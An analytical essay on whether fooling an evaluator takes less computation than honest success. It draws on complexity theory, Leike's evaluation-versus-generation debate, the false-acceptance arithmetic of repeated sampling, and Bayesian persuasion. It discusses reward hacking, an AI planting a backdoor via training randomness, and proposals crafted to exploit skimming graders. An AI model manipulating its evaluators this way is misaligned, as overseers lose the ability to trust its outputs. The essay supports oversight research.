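# Is Manipulating an Evaluator Computationally Cheaper Than Succeeding Honestly?

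## The worry and the computing concepts needed to examine it

A laboratory asks an AI system for a long research proposal. A reader grades the proposal, and the training procedure uses the grade as a reward, adjusting the system to make outputs like the high-graded ones more likely. Developers train many language models in roughly this way and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. A top grade can go to a proposal for research that would work, or to a proposal for research that would fail because of an assumption in an appendix that the reader will skim.

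The worry is that a proposal that convinces readers but doesn't work is easier to find than one that works. The system has to solve the research problem, or a good part of it, to write a working proposal, but it may need only a good model of what readers like and what they don't check to write one that gets a good grade. If writing the convincing proposal takes less computation, a system with limited compute will tend to find it first, and the reward will then reinforce writing proposals that way.

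An *evaluator* is the person, program or rule that accepts, rejects or scores an output. *Honest success* means winning acceptance with an output that does the task as intended. *Manipulation* means winning acceptance, or a higher score, by changing what the evaluator sees or believes without doing the task as intended. *Search compute* is the computation needed to find an output of a given kind. The worry is that manipulation takes less search compute than honest success.

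Whether manipulation takes less computation than honest work is a separate question from whether the system wants to deceive anyone. A procedure that generates drafts at random and keeps the one with the highest grade has no wishes, yet it still ends up with whichever kind of high-graded draft it finds first. It is disputed whether counting the persuasive proposals and the good ones is enough to settle which kind that will be. A system that does want to deceive might find that honest work earns a good grade with less computation.

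### Search problems and their difficulty

Computational complexity theory compares how much computation it takes to find different things. A *search problem* gives an input and a condition, and the task is to find an object that meets the condition. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): given the record of who is friends with whom on Facebook, find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The research proposal poses two search problems with the same input. The condition is "would work" in one and "would fail, but this reader will give it a top grade" in the other.

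The class *P* contains, loosely speaking, the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A search can be fast even when the number of candidates is enormous. For example, if a cable can run between any two of 100 towns, there are 10<sup>196</sup> ways to link them all without a redundant cable. Yet repeatedly adding the cheapest cable that joins two towns not yet connected quickly finds the cheapest network. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports a new algorithm for this problem whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input.

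*NP* is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, however long they take to find. One example is coloring a map with three colors so that no two neighbors match. Checking a coloring requires looking at each border once, though finding one may take a lot of trial and error. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and it was still open in December 2026. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, and Aaronson put his confidence at 96 percent in November. Opinions vary more on the prospects for a proof. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime, while Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote Aaronson as feeling that one is "not far".

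A *reduction* translates one problem into another, so that a method for solving the second also solves the first. For instance, coloring a map with three colors reduces to satisfying a logical formula. Each country gets three true-or-false variables, one per color. The formula has one clause per country, which requires at least one of that country's variables to be true, and one clause per border and color, which requires that the two neighbors not both have that color. Any assignment that makes the whole formula true yields a legal coloring. Satisfying formulas is therefore at least as hard as coloring maps, because a fast method for satisfying formulas would also give a fast method for coloring maps.

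A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be satisfied when each of its clauses joins three variables or their negations. If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. To show that manipulating some evaluator is hard, one has to reduce a known hard problem to the manipulator's problem. A reduction in the other direction shows only that manipulation is no harder than the known problem.

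NP-hardness also concerns only the *worst case*. A method can fail on a few contrived inputs and still do well on the *typical case*, the inputs that people meet in practice or draw at random. For example, a map with four countries that all border each other is easy to judge, because it plainly has no three-coloring. Fortnow points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work fine on the problems people care about, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he adds that examples of real problems that still need P = NP are running out. So even if manipulation were proven NP-hard, manipulating this reader on this proposal could still be easy. Likewise, a proof that honest work is NP-hard would not show that it is hard in a particular case.

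Many theorems rest on the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. It holds that 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some constant *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts how OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Every lower bound that depends on the hypothesis has lost its support. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm differs from trying every assignment only on inputs with at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Complexity theorems describe how the computing resources a problem needs grow with input size, and they may imply nothing about the instances anyone will ever face.

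Some tasks don't need an *exact* solution. Suppose a city wants to buy as few cameras as possible and place them at junctions so that every street has one at one or both ends. Finding the minimum is NP-hard, but an *approximation* is much easier. The city can pick any street without a camera, put cameras at both its ends, and repeat until every street is covered. No two of the picked streets share a junction, so even the best plan needs a separate camera for each, and this method never uses more than twice the minimum. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), listed beating that factor of two among the tasks that unproved conjectures implied were extremely hard. OpenAI has since proved the relevant one, the unique games conjecture, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). So if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee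 a constant factor below two. Approximation matters here because a manipulator seldom needs the most persuasive proposal possible, only one that the evaluator will accept. A theorem about the difficulty of optimal deception may not apply to finding such a proposal.

The last concept is the *oracle*, an imaginary source that answers each question in one step. Suppose an oracle can tell whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and we have a satisfiable formula with 50 variables. We set the first variable to true and ask whether the formula can still be satisfied. If not, we set it to false. Repeating this for each variable finds a satisfying assignment in 50 questions, whereas blind search might try about a quadrillion candidates. In work on AI oversight, the oracle often stands for human judgment, so the theorist counts the questions but not the thinking behind each answer. This is a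 large simplification, and the choice of oracle can decide the result. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions in passing that P equals NP relative to some oracles but not others.

Tasks that look similar can require very different amounts of computation. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables the two formulas still differ only in their signs. Yet a computer can calculate determinants quickly, while calculating the permanent is as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that no polynomial-size scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Fortnow explains the proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). "Write a good proposal" and "write a proposal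 that the reader will think good" also differ by only a few words, and we can't tell from the wording which task takes less computation, or how much less.

### The claim that evaluation is easier than generation

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI when he made the case, is the best-known advocate of a hopeful answer to this worry. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) calls it a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His main example is a code base written by a language model. A person reading it will miss subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a line and supplies an input on which it fails, the person can confirm that bug far more easily than find it unaided. He argues that the same is true of sports, where spectators can tell who is winning even if they could never play at that level, and of smartphones, which buyers compare without being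 able to build one. He also cites the common belief that P ≠ NP.

Leike's written version, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), adds the examples of jobs (no company could spend as long assessing employees as they spend working) and academic research. Leike estimates that writing a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of the decisions. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time, so this is less impressive than it looks. Leike also reports 94 percent agreement on accepting the top-rated papers, which is stronger evidence of a real signal. But both figures measure agreement, and two committees can agree because the same polish impressed them both.

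The AI researcher Jason Wei has since called this idea "asymmetry of verification". *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* observes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while checking whether the site works is quick. This is true if "works" means that the pages load and the photos appear, but a site that leaks its users' passwords also passes that check.

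Leike's audience challenged the principle that evaluating is easier than generating, and he granted exceptions. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to judge whether a scribble is your signature. A listener replied that digital signatures are the reverse, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Further exceptions in the written version include nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label because a buyer would need a laboratory to find out. They also include code that might contain a trojan, since a reviewer can't safely run it and rewriting it from scratch could take less work than finding the hidden flaw.

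He also raised the worry himself, telling the audience that an AI rewarded for alignment proposals would have an incentive to produce ones that look good to people but have a fundamental flaw. He answered partly that if nobody can evaluate such research more easily than produce it, human researchers who find a solution cannot convince their colleagues either. This is a fair point about human researchers, who mostly try to be right, but it applies less well to a process that selects proposals for their effect on the reader.

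### Two different comparisons

In an objection to Leike, a commenter on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that optimizing for strategies that look promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer, and concluded that evaluation isn't really easier than generation. The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it conflates two comparisons that share only one term.

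Let *E* be the effort an evaluator needs to check an output, *H* the effort a worker needs to succeed honestly, and *M* the effort the worker needs to manipulate the evaluator. Leike claims that *E* < *H*, which compares the evaluator with the worker. The worry is that *M* < *H*, which compares two things the worker might do. Leike's conference figures put *H* at 1,000 hours and *E* at 12 but don't include *M*. His claim holds on these figures whatever *M* is. The worry would also be correct if writing a worthless paper that passes review took 100 hours, but not if faking the results convincingly took 2,000.

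A Sudoku puzzle shows the same thing. A grader who checks every row, column and box spends far less effort than the solver and catches every wrong grid, so manipulation is impossible. If the grader checks only the rows, evaluation takes even less effort and Leike's inequality holds by a wider margin. But the solver can now get full marks in a minute or two by filling the gaps in each row with the missing digits and ignoring the columns. Handwritten signatures fail both inequalities, because the owner signs in a second, while an examiner needs longer to judge the result and a forger needs practice.

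The belief that P ≠ NP, which Leike offers as support, has no direct bearing on the worry, because in an NP problem the checker tests whether the task has been done. Any graph coloring that passes the check, for example, is correct. The reader of a research proposal instead judges how good it seems, and manipulation is possible only because that impression can differ from the proposal's actual quality.

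The two comparisons affect each other through the evaluator's budget. When checking takes little computation, the evaluator can do more of it, which can increase the computation that manipulation requires. Leike reports that critiques written by a model helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. How much that raises *M* depends on whether the extra flaws are the ones a manipulator would rely on, and he warns that outputs built to mislead may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. His example is an AI that plants a backdoor in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, a trick that a reviewer who has never heard of it will miss. Although that reviewer is easy to fool, the deception probably takes more computation than honest work, because the saboteur still has to write training code that works and then has to hide the backdoor as well.

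## What it means for manipulation to be cheaper

The argument for worrying about manipulation has four premises about an *optimizer*, which is any process that searches for outputs. The optimizer can be a training procedure, a system working on a single task, or a program that generates many drafts and keeps the best.

1. The optimizer keeps outputs because the evaluator accepts them, whether or not they are good.
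2. Some bad outputs exist that the evaluator would accept.
3. Those bad outputs cost less to find than good outputs that the evaluator would accept.
4. The optimizer settles on whichever accepted outputs cost least to find.

If all four hold, the optimizer ends up manipulating the evaluator. If any of them fails, it may not.

Premise 1 is true by construction when the evaluator's grade is the whole reward. It is false for a model trained only to imitate existing research, which a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposed as a way around the problem. Such a model would copy researchers' honest mistakes, but its training would not favor mistakes that fool a grader. Premise 2 fails for a checker that tests the task itself, like one that checks every border of a colored map, and holds for nearly any person reading a long document. Premise 4 depends on how optimizers behave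 in practice. It has some support from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), in which language models cheated less often as the cheat became harder to find. But an optimizer with computation to spare might pass over a bad output that takes little computation for a good one with a higher grade.

That leaves premise 3. A tempting but empty argument for it is that winning a reader's acceptance must be easier than winning it honestly, because a proposal only has to look good to be accepted, and winning honestly requires that it also be good.

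The reasoning is correct as long as "easier" means "no harder", but the result is trivial. Any method for finding good proposals that the reader accepts is also a method for finding proposals that the reader accepts. This is true of every task and every evaluator, including evaluators that nobody can fool. If a calculator marks an arithmetic test, getting full marks is no harder than answering every question correctly, because there is no other way to get them. The least effort needed to get a proposal accepted is the smaller of *H* (honest effort) and *M* (manipulative effort), which can never be more than *H*. Premise 3 holds only if *M* is less than *H*.

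### Four meanings of "cheaper"

"Cost less to find" can mean at least four different things, and manipulation can take fewer resources than honest success in one sense but far more in another.

In the simplest sense, manipulation is cheaper when most of the possible outputs that an evaluator would accept are bad. For example, it is cheaper if more than half of all possible ten-page proposals that a reader would give a top grade would fail in practice. This count depends on the evaluator and the kind of output, but not on how anyone searches for outputs.

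Cheaper can also mean taking fewer random draws. If one in *k* drafts from a generator is a bad draft that the evaluator accepts, finding one takes *k* drafts on average. This agrees with the count only if the generator is equally likely to produce every possible document, and such a generator would produce almost only gibberish. Real generators strongly favor some outputs over others. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports how many of 10,000 sampled answers were correct for each of a set of math problems, and on many problems correct answers were rare but did appear. A model that was better at math would produce them more often, although the number of possible wrong answers would be the same.

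Neither measure accounts for search methods better than blind sampling. Someone writing a proposal can reason about the research problem, or about the reader, and skip nearly all the drafts that blind sampling would go through. So a third meaning of "cheaper" is that the best algorithm for finding a bad accepted output takes less computation than the best algorithm for finding a good one. The comparison between *M* and *H* should use this meaning.

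Whether manipulation takes less computation than honest success depends on which methods are compared. For any single task, the fastest algorithm prints a stored answer, which takes almost no time but is useless to anyone who doesn't already have the answer. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by asking how the required computation grows over a whole family of tasks. For one proposal and one reader, the comparison must be between the best methods the optimizer could realistically have, and it must include the computation used to learn how the reader thinks.

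Some detection methods already rely on manipulation taking less computation than honest success. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tries to detect reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, by measuring how much reasoning a model needs to get its reward. This can work when the model has found a shortcut, but it would not distinguish honest work from manipulation that took just as much reasoning.

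Finally, "cheaper" may mean less computation per task over many tasks, since a trick can be hard to discover but easy to reuse. Suppose it takes 500 hours of computation to learn that a certain reader never opens appendices, and one more hour to write each bad proposal that exploits this, while an honest proposal takes 100 hours. Manipulation then takes 501 hours for a single proposal, but it is cheaper in total from the sixth proposal onward, and over a hundred proposals it averages six hours each. This may be the most relevant sense for AI, because training runs grade a system many thousands of times, often with the same evaluator. But honest skill also carries over between tasks. If practice cut the honest time to five hours per proposal, honesty would be cheaper over a hundred proposals. The 500 hours would also be wasted if the reader started opening appendices.

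### The counting argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, told Leike in a comment that evaluation isn't really easier than generation. His main opponent in the thread was Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He asked whether Wentworth meant only that AI systems would be better at persuasion than at alignment research, or that even a person trying to write a convincing alignment proposal would find it much easier to trick the reader than to write a good one.

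Wentworth answered by comparing the number of possible ten-page documents that some human evaluator would consider good alignment proposals with the number that would also be good. He argued that in a space with very many dimensions, adding any condition that isn't simple shrinks the set exponentially. "Looks good and is good" has one more complicated condition than "looks good", so exponentially fewer documents satisfy it. He said explicitly that "easier" referred to this difference in numbers.

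Another commenter illustrated the idea with numbers. There are 2<sup>10000</sup> strings of 10,000 bits, which is roughly the length of a long paragraph. Perhaps 2<sup>200</sup> of them are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and perhaps 2<sup>100</sup> of those are correct. Then about one promising proposal in 10<sup>30</sup> is correct. Finding a correct one takes another 100 bits of selection for correctness, equivalent to halving the set of promising proposals 100 times, and selecting harder for appearance won't provide those bits.

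A reply in the same thread conceded that the number of persuasive proposals probably shrinks as the evaluator gets more time. Its guesses were 2<sup>300</sup> in a training loop, 2<sup>250</sup> if Christiano thought for a day, 2<sup>200</sup> for a month and 2<sup>150</sup> for five years. Even the last figure leaves about a quadrillion persuasive proposals for every correct one.

These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate what the argument implies. An evaluator who accepts 2<sup>150</sup> strings out of 2<sup>10000</sup> wrongly accepts about one bad string in 2<sup>9850</sup>. No real evaluator has ever come close to that accuracy, yet by this count almost everything the evaluator accepts is still bad. Christiano called it obviously wrong that manipulation should stay easier until the evaluator is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement, and they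 did not pursue it further.

Christiano also pointed out that the counting argument applies equally to human authors. If it were decisive, nearly everything people write to look like good alignment research would be persuasive and wrong. He thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true". It isn't what happens when competent people try to be right. The commenter with the figures also said that truth-seeking researchers only ever reach a tiny part of the space of persuasive ideas, and that most of what they reach is true. The count is the same for them as for a con artist, so it can't explain why they are right more often.

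Wentworth answered that people can look at the process that generates their own ideas, and can trust that process instead of only the result. If they explain their thinking, others get some of the same benefit, because it is harder for a human to fake a whole train of thought than to fake its conclusion. He expected AI systems to think so differently from people that it would be easier for them to fake a train of thought that humans can follow than to follow one themselves. He may be right, but this is a claim about which kinds of thinking are easy for an AI, and counting documents would not establish it.

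The counting argument also has a gap. Requiring that things be good as well as look good shrinks the set only if some things that look good are not. When an evaluator tests the task itself, everything that looks good is good, so the extra condition removes nothing. The claim that it removes all but an exponentially small fraction assumes that the evaluator's impression leaves most of the quality undetermined. This assumption is plausible for a ten-minute skim but much less plausible after five years of study by someone who knows the field, and it is the point in dispute.

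Christiano preferred to estimate effort directly, by imagining that the work goes to sociopathic humans who care only about getting paid. He thought that fooling the evaluator is obviously easier when the evaluation is short. When it is long and equally well-informed critics point out holes, he expected that it "rapidly becomes easier to just do good work", depending on the kind of work. *M* therefore rises with the length of the evaluation while *H* stays about the same, so beyond some length *M* exceeds *H*. This answer addresses the right quantity, but Christiano offered it as an intuition and did not estimate how long the evaluation would have to be.

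The evaluation needed to make honest work take less computation than manipulation could be very long. Another participant in the thread thought that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and gave the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Christiano replied that it's easier to recognize a good cryptosystem than to invent one, but that comparison doesn't cover how hard it is to make a bad cryptosystem look good. The other participant answered that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken a tenth of the effort cryptographers had spent learning what a good cipher looks like, mostly by discovering kinds of attack, and that there was still no proof AES is secure. If the evaluator of a research proposal first has to discover how such proposals fail, the evaluation might take a field decades.

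Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess is that Christiano believes verifying solutions is generally easy in some absolute sense, which is a stronger claim than that verification is easier than generation. Whether or not Christiano holds it, the stronger claim is the one that matters for manipulation, because checking a proposal could take a hundredth of the work of writing it and still take far more work than any evaluator will do.

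### Acceptance by random draws

The count ignores how outputs are generated. The simplest generator produces drafts at random. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of its drafts is good, and that the evaluator accepts 95% of good drafts and 1% of bad ones. The 1% is the *false acceptance rate*, the probability that the evaluator accepts a bad output.

The chance that a draft is both good and accepted is 0.001 × 0.95, or 0.00095, so getting a good draft accepted takes about 1,053 draws on average. The chance that a draft is both bad and accepted is 0.999 × 0.01, or 0.00999, so getting a bad draft accepted takes about 100 draws. Of all accepted drafts, 91% are bad, even though the evaluator judges about 99% of drafts correctly and nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

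In general, let *p* be the share of drafts that are good, *c* the probability that the evaluator accepts a good one and *f* the false acceptance rate. Bad acceptances take fewer draws whenever *f*(1 − *p*) is greater than *cp*. The two costs are equal when *f* = *cp*/(1 − *p*), which comes to about 0.095% here. So to make good acceptances as cheap as bad ones, this evaluator would have to make about a tenth as many false acceptances. The threshold is always close to the share of good drafts, which means that the same evaluator can be strict enough for an easy task and hopeless for a hard one:

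| Good drafts | Draws per bad acceptance | Draws per good acceptance | Accepted drafts that are bad | False acceptance rate at which costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 111 | 11 | 9% | 10.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 101 | 105 | 51% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,053 | 91% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10,526 | 99% | 0.0095% |

The same thing happens within a mixed batch of tasks. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied language models that get repeated attempts at programming problems, with unit tests (short automatic checks that run the code) as the evaluator. A false positive was a program that passed the tests but had subtle bugs. The more attempts it took to pass, the more likely a false positive became. This happens because the easy problems drop out after a few attempts, leaving those on which correct programs are rare. The attempts themselves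 don't get worse, since the model doesn't remember its failures. When false positives carried a penalty, further sampling quickly stopped helping and could even do harm.

*NOVA* (2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of AI systems that search for new knowledge. As fewer valid results remain undiscovered, even a verifier with a small false positive rate comes to accept mostly invalid new results. The system then generates its next candidates partly from the results it has kept, so it repeats and reinforces its errors. Training a model on an evaluator's grades creates the same feedback loop.

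Sampling more doesn't solve the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that generates candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Its chance of success is the probability that the evaluator accepts at least one candidate, multiplied by the share of accepted candidates that are good. With the numbers above, 100 draws give a 5.8% chance of submitting a good draft, while 1,000 draws and a million draws both give 8.7%.

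More checking can help, depending on why the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose the evaluator judges each draft twice and accepts it only if it passes both times. If the two judgments err independently, the false acceptance rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the share of accepted drafts that are bad falls from 91% to 10%. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that repeated judgments of the same candidate are not independent. For example, a reader who skims the appendix the first time will probably skim it again and miss the same errors.

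Taking a majority vote over many judgments can even make matters worse. Suppose the 1% comes entirely from one bad draft in 60, where the evaluator misses the flaw 60% of the time, and the evaluator always catches the flaws in the other bad drafts. A vote over enough judgments will accept all of these misleading drafts, raising the share of accepted drafts that are bad from 91% to 94%. If the evaluator missed the flaw only 40% of the time, the vote would reject them all. A manipulator therefore only needs a flaw that the evaluator misses slightly more than half the time, because adding more votes won't filter it out.

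Rejecting good work does much less harm than accepting bad work. Leike made this point in the thread under his post, where he argued that if an evaluator misses many good proposals, more compute can make up for it by generating more proposals. If an evaluator accepted only 10% of good drafts but also only one bad draft in 100,000, the first acceptance would take about 9,100 draws instead of 91, but the share of accepted drafts that are bad would drop from 91% to 9%. However, Leike doubted that unaided humans could avoid accepting bad alignment proposals altogether, and was more hopeful about evaluators with AI assistance.

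All these figures assume that drafts are produced at random, but neither a manipulator nor an honest worker has to search that way. The evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of ordinary bad drafts, but it might accept 80% of bad drafts written to exploit the fact that it never opens appendices. A skilled researcher might write a good draft one time in five instead of one time in 1,000. Either change would greatly change how the computation needed for manipulation compares with that needed for honest work, even with the same task and evaluator.

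### Rare outputs can be easy to find

There are about 10<sup>158</sup> ways to order a list of 100 different names, and only one is alphabetical. Random shuffling would almost certainly never find it, yet a standard sorting method needs fewer than 600 comparisons between names. Suppose the evaluator checks only whether the right name comes first. Nearly 10<sup>156</sup> orders pass this check, and all but one of them are wrong. To manipulate this evaluator, a system finds the alphabetically first name, which takes 99 comparisons, and lists the others in any order. Manipulation therefore takes less computation than sorting the list, but only by a factor of about six. Judging only by how many orders pass and how many are correct, one would have expected a factor of nearly 10<sup>156</sup>.

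In other tasks, manipulation can take far less computation than honest success, the same amount, or more. For example, a system might be asked to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given 600-digit number, which was made by multiplying two secret 300-digit primes. No published method would let an ordinary computer do this in a human lifetime. But if the number ends in 7 and the evaluator checks only the last digit of the product, the system can pass by submitting 3 and 9, which takes almost no computation.

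If the evaluator instead multiplies the two submitted numbers in full, which takes a computer a fraction of a second, manipulation is impossible. The honest task is as hard as before, and a system that can't do it fails. A harder honest task makes cheating more attractive only if there is some way to cheat.

Manipulation is possible but harder than honesty for a company that stores a customer's one-megabyte file and has to return an exact copy. The customer has kept only a 256-bit *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file with a public formula, and accepts any one-megabyte file with the same fingerprint. There are 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> files of that size and only 2<sup>256</sup> fingerprints, so about 2<sup>7,999,744</sup> different files would pass, and only one of them is the customer's. Random draws therefore favor manipulation, because a random file is more likely to be an acceptable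 forgery than the original by a factor with about 2.4 million digits.

Yet the company can copy the original in milliseconds. To forge an acceptable substitute, it would have to find a different file with the same fingerprint. If the hash is well designed, no published method could do that within the age of the universe, even on all the world's computers. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. Anyone can check a forgery quickly, so a fast method exists if P = NP. The security also depends on the length of the fingerprint the customer kept. A laptop could match a 16-bit fingerprint in seconds by trying about 65,000 files.

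## Choosing what a rational evaluator learns: Bayesian persuasion

A reader who never opens appendices is easy to exploit because she doesn't allow for what she hasn't seen. Economists have studied an evaluator who does allow for it. She knows how often the claims that reach her are true, that the sender is biased, and how he chooses what to show her, and she draws the right conclusions. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can still get her to accept twice as many claims as she would under full disclosure, without lying.

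Their model starts with a *state of the world*, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Both parties know the *prior*, the probability of each state. The sender chooses a *signaling scheme*, a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. He announces the scheme before he learns the state and can't depart from it later, an assumption economists call *commitment*. The evaluator sees the message, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each state, and takes the action that is best for her. If two actions are equally good for her, she takes the one the sender prefers.

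In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor who wants convictions and the evaluator is a judge who wants correct verdicts. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without an investigation she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30. But the prosecutor chooses which forensic tests to run, and his best option is a test that every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent defendants fail. Then 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants fail. Each of them is 50 percent likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She does this knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor picked the test to maximize convictions.

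The judge's beliefs are still right on average. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and at 0 in the other 40 percent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. Every scheme gives this average, and any distribution of beliefs with this average can be produced by some scheme. The sender can therefore steer the judge but can't systematically mislead her: when she gives each defendant in a group a 0.5 probability of guilt, half of them are guilty. Still, the investigation doesn't help her, because she judges 70 of every 100 defendants correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

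The prosecutor gains because the judge's verdict changes only when her belief in the defendant's guilt crosses a threshold. Her belief can rise from 30 to 49 percent, or fall to zero, without changing the verdict, so he leaves as little incriminating evidence as possible against defendants she will acquit anyway. A sender can exploit a reader of research proposals in the same way if she only accepts or rejects them. If she instead gave each proposal a score equal to her probability that it would work, the average score would equal the share of proposals that work, whatever the sender chose to reveal, and he would gain nothing from persuasion.

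A stricter threshold would also help the judge. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt reached *t*, the prosecutor would choose a test that just reached it, and would get 30/*t* convictions per 100 defendants:

| Judge's threshold | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 | 99.7 |

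This works only if the judge commits to it in advance, and in this model only the sender (the prosecutor) can commit. Without that commitment, a judge who cares only about this verdict will convict once a test result makes guilt 60 percent likely, and a prosecutor who knows that will never offer her a better test.

### Keeping the sender to his scheme

If the prosecutor could secretly run the test twice and report only a failure, about 67 percent of innocent defendants would fail at least once. The defendants with a reported failure would then include about 47 innocent people and the 30 guilty ones, so each would have only a 39 percent chance of being guilty. A judge who knew about the second test would therefore acquit everyone. If she didn't know, the prosecutor would have lied about his scheme and the model would no longer apply.

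Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption by citing cases where something holds the sender to his scheme. American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if its sponsors registered it before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a sender without commitment can never do better than one with it, however he communicates, so the 60 convictions are an upper bound. A sender can sometimes reach the bound without commitment. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), he can do so in one such setting if the evaluator has a suitable action for punishing him.

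Cryptography might enforce the sender's promise where no law does. Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, considers a sender who can prove that any message he releases came from the announced scheme, but who can read the message before releasing it and suppress it if he dislikes it. To prevent this, the evaluator has to receive the message without the sender seeing it. Azar proves that doing so is equivalent in cryptographic power to secure two-party computation, which lets two parties compute a joint result without showing each other their private inputs. That technique depends on some problems being too hard for either party to solve, so computational hardness can make this kind of persuasion possible by making the sender's promise credible. This is beneficial in Azar's main application, where a bank regulator wants to publish stress-test results without setting off a panic.

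### Computing the best scheme

The sender never needs more than one message per action. If two messages both lead the judge to acquit, merging them doesn't change the verdict. Each message can therefore be a recommended action, and the scheme only has to be *persuasive*, meaning that the evaluator does at least as well by following each recommendation as by doing anything else.

Let *x* be the probability that the prosecutor recommends conviction when the defendant is guilty, and *y* the probability that he does so when the defendant is innocent. He wants to maximize 0.3*x* + 0.7*y*. The judge follows the recommendation if at least half of the defendants the prosecutor recommends convicting are guilty, which means 0.3*x* ≥ 0.7*y*. Neither probability can exceed 1, so the best choice is *x* = 1 and *y* = 3/7.

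This is a *linear program*, the problem of maximizing a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, and computers solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size. In general, let *λ*(*θ*) be the prior probability of state *θ*, let *s*(*θ*, *i*) and *r*(*θ*, *i*) be the payoffs of the sender and the evaluator if she takes action *i* in that state, and let *φ*(*θ*, *i*) be the probability of recommending *i*. The sender chooses *φ* to maximize

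Σ<sub>*θ*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *λ*(*θ*) *φ*(*θ*, *i*) *s*(*θ*, *i*)

subject to these conditions:

- Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *φ*(*θ*, *i*) = 1 for every state *θ*, with no *φ*(*θ*, *i*) below zero.
- Σ<sub>*θ*</sub> *λ*(*θ*) *φ*(*θ*, *i*) [*r*(*θ*, *i*) − *r*(*θ*, *j*)] ≥ 0 for every recommended action *i* and every alternative *j*.

The second condition is persuasiveness. The program has one unknown for each state-action pair, which is manageable when there are few states.

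*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) gives an example that shows how quickly the number of states can grow. An adviser knows the prospects of two stocks, one of which an investor will buy. Each stock is independently low, moderate or high with equal probability, and pays the investor 0, slightly more than 1, or 2 in the short term. The adviser wants her to buy a moderate stock, because only moderate stocks do well in the long term. If he reveals everything, or nothing, she buys a moderate stock a third of the time. If he recommends the moderate stock whenever there is exactly one, and otherwise picks at random, she does best by following his advice, and she buys a moderate stock five times in nine.

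With two stocks there are nine states and 18 unknowns. With 20 stocks there are about 3.5 billion states and 70 billion unknowns, although the description of the problem is hardly longer. Dughmi and Xu found that whether the sender can avoid writing down the whole program depends on how the payoffs of the different actions are related.

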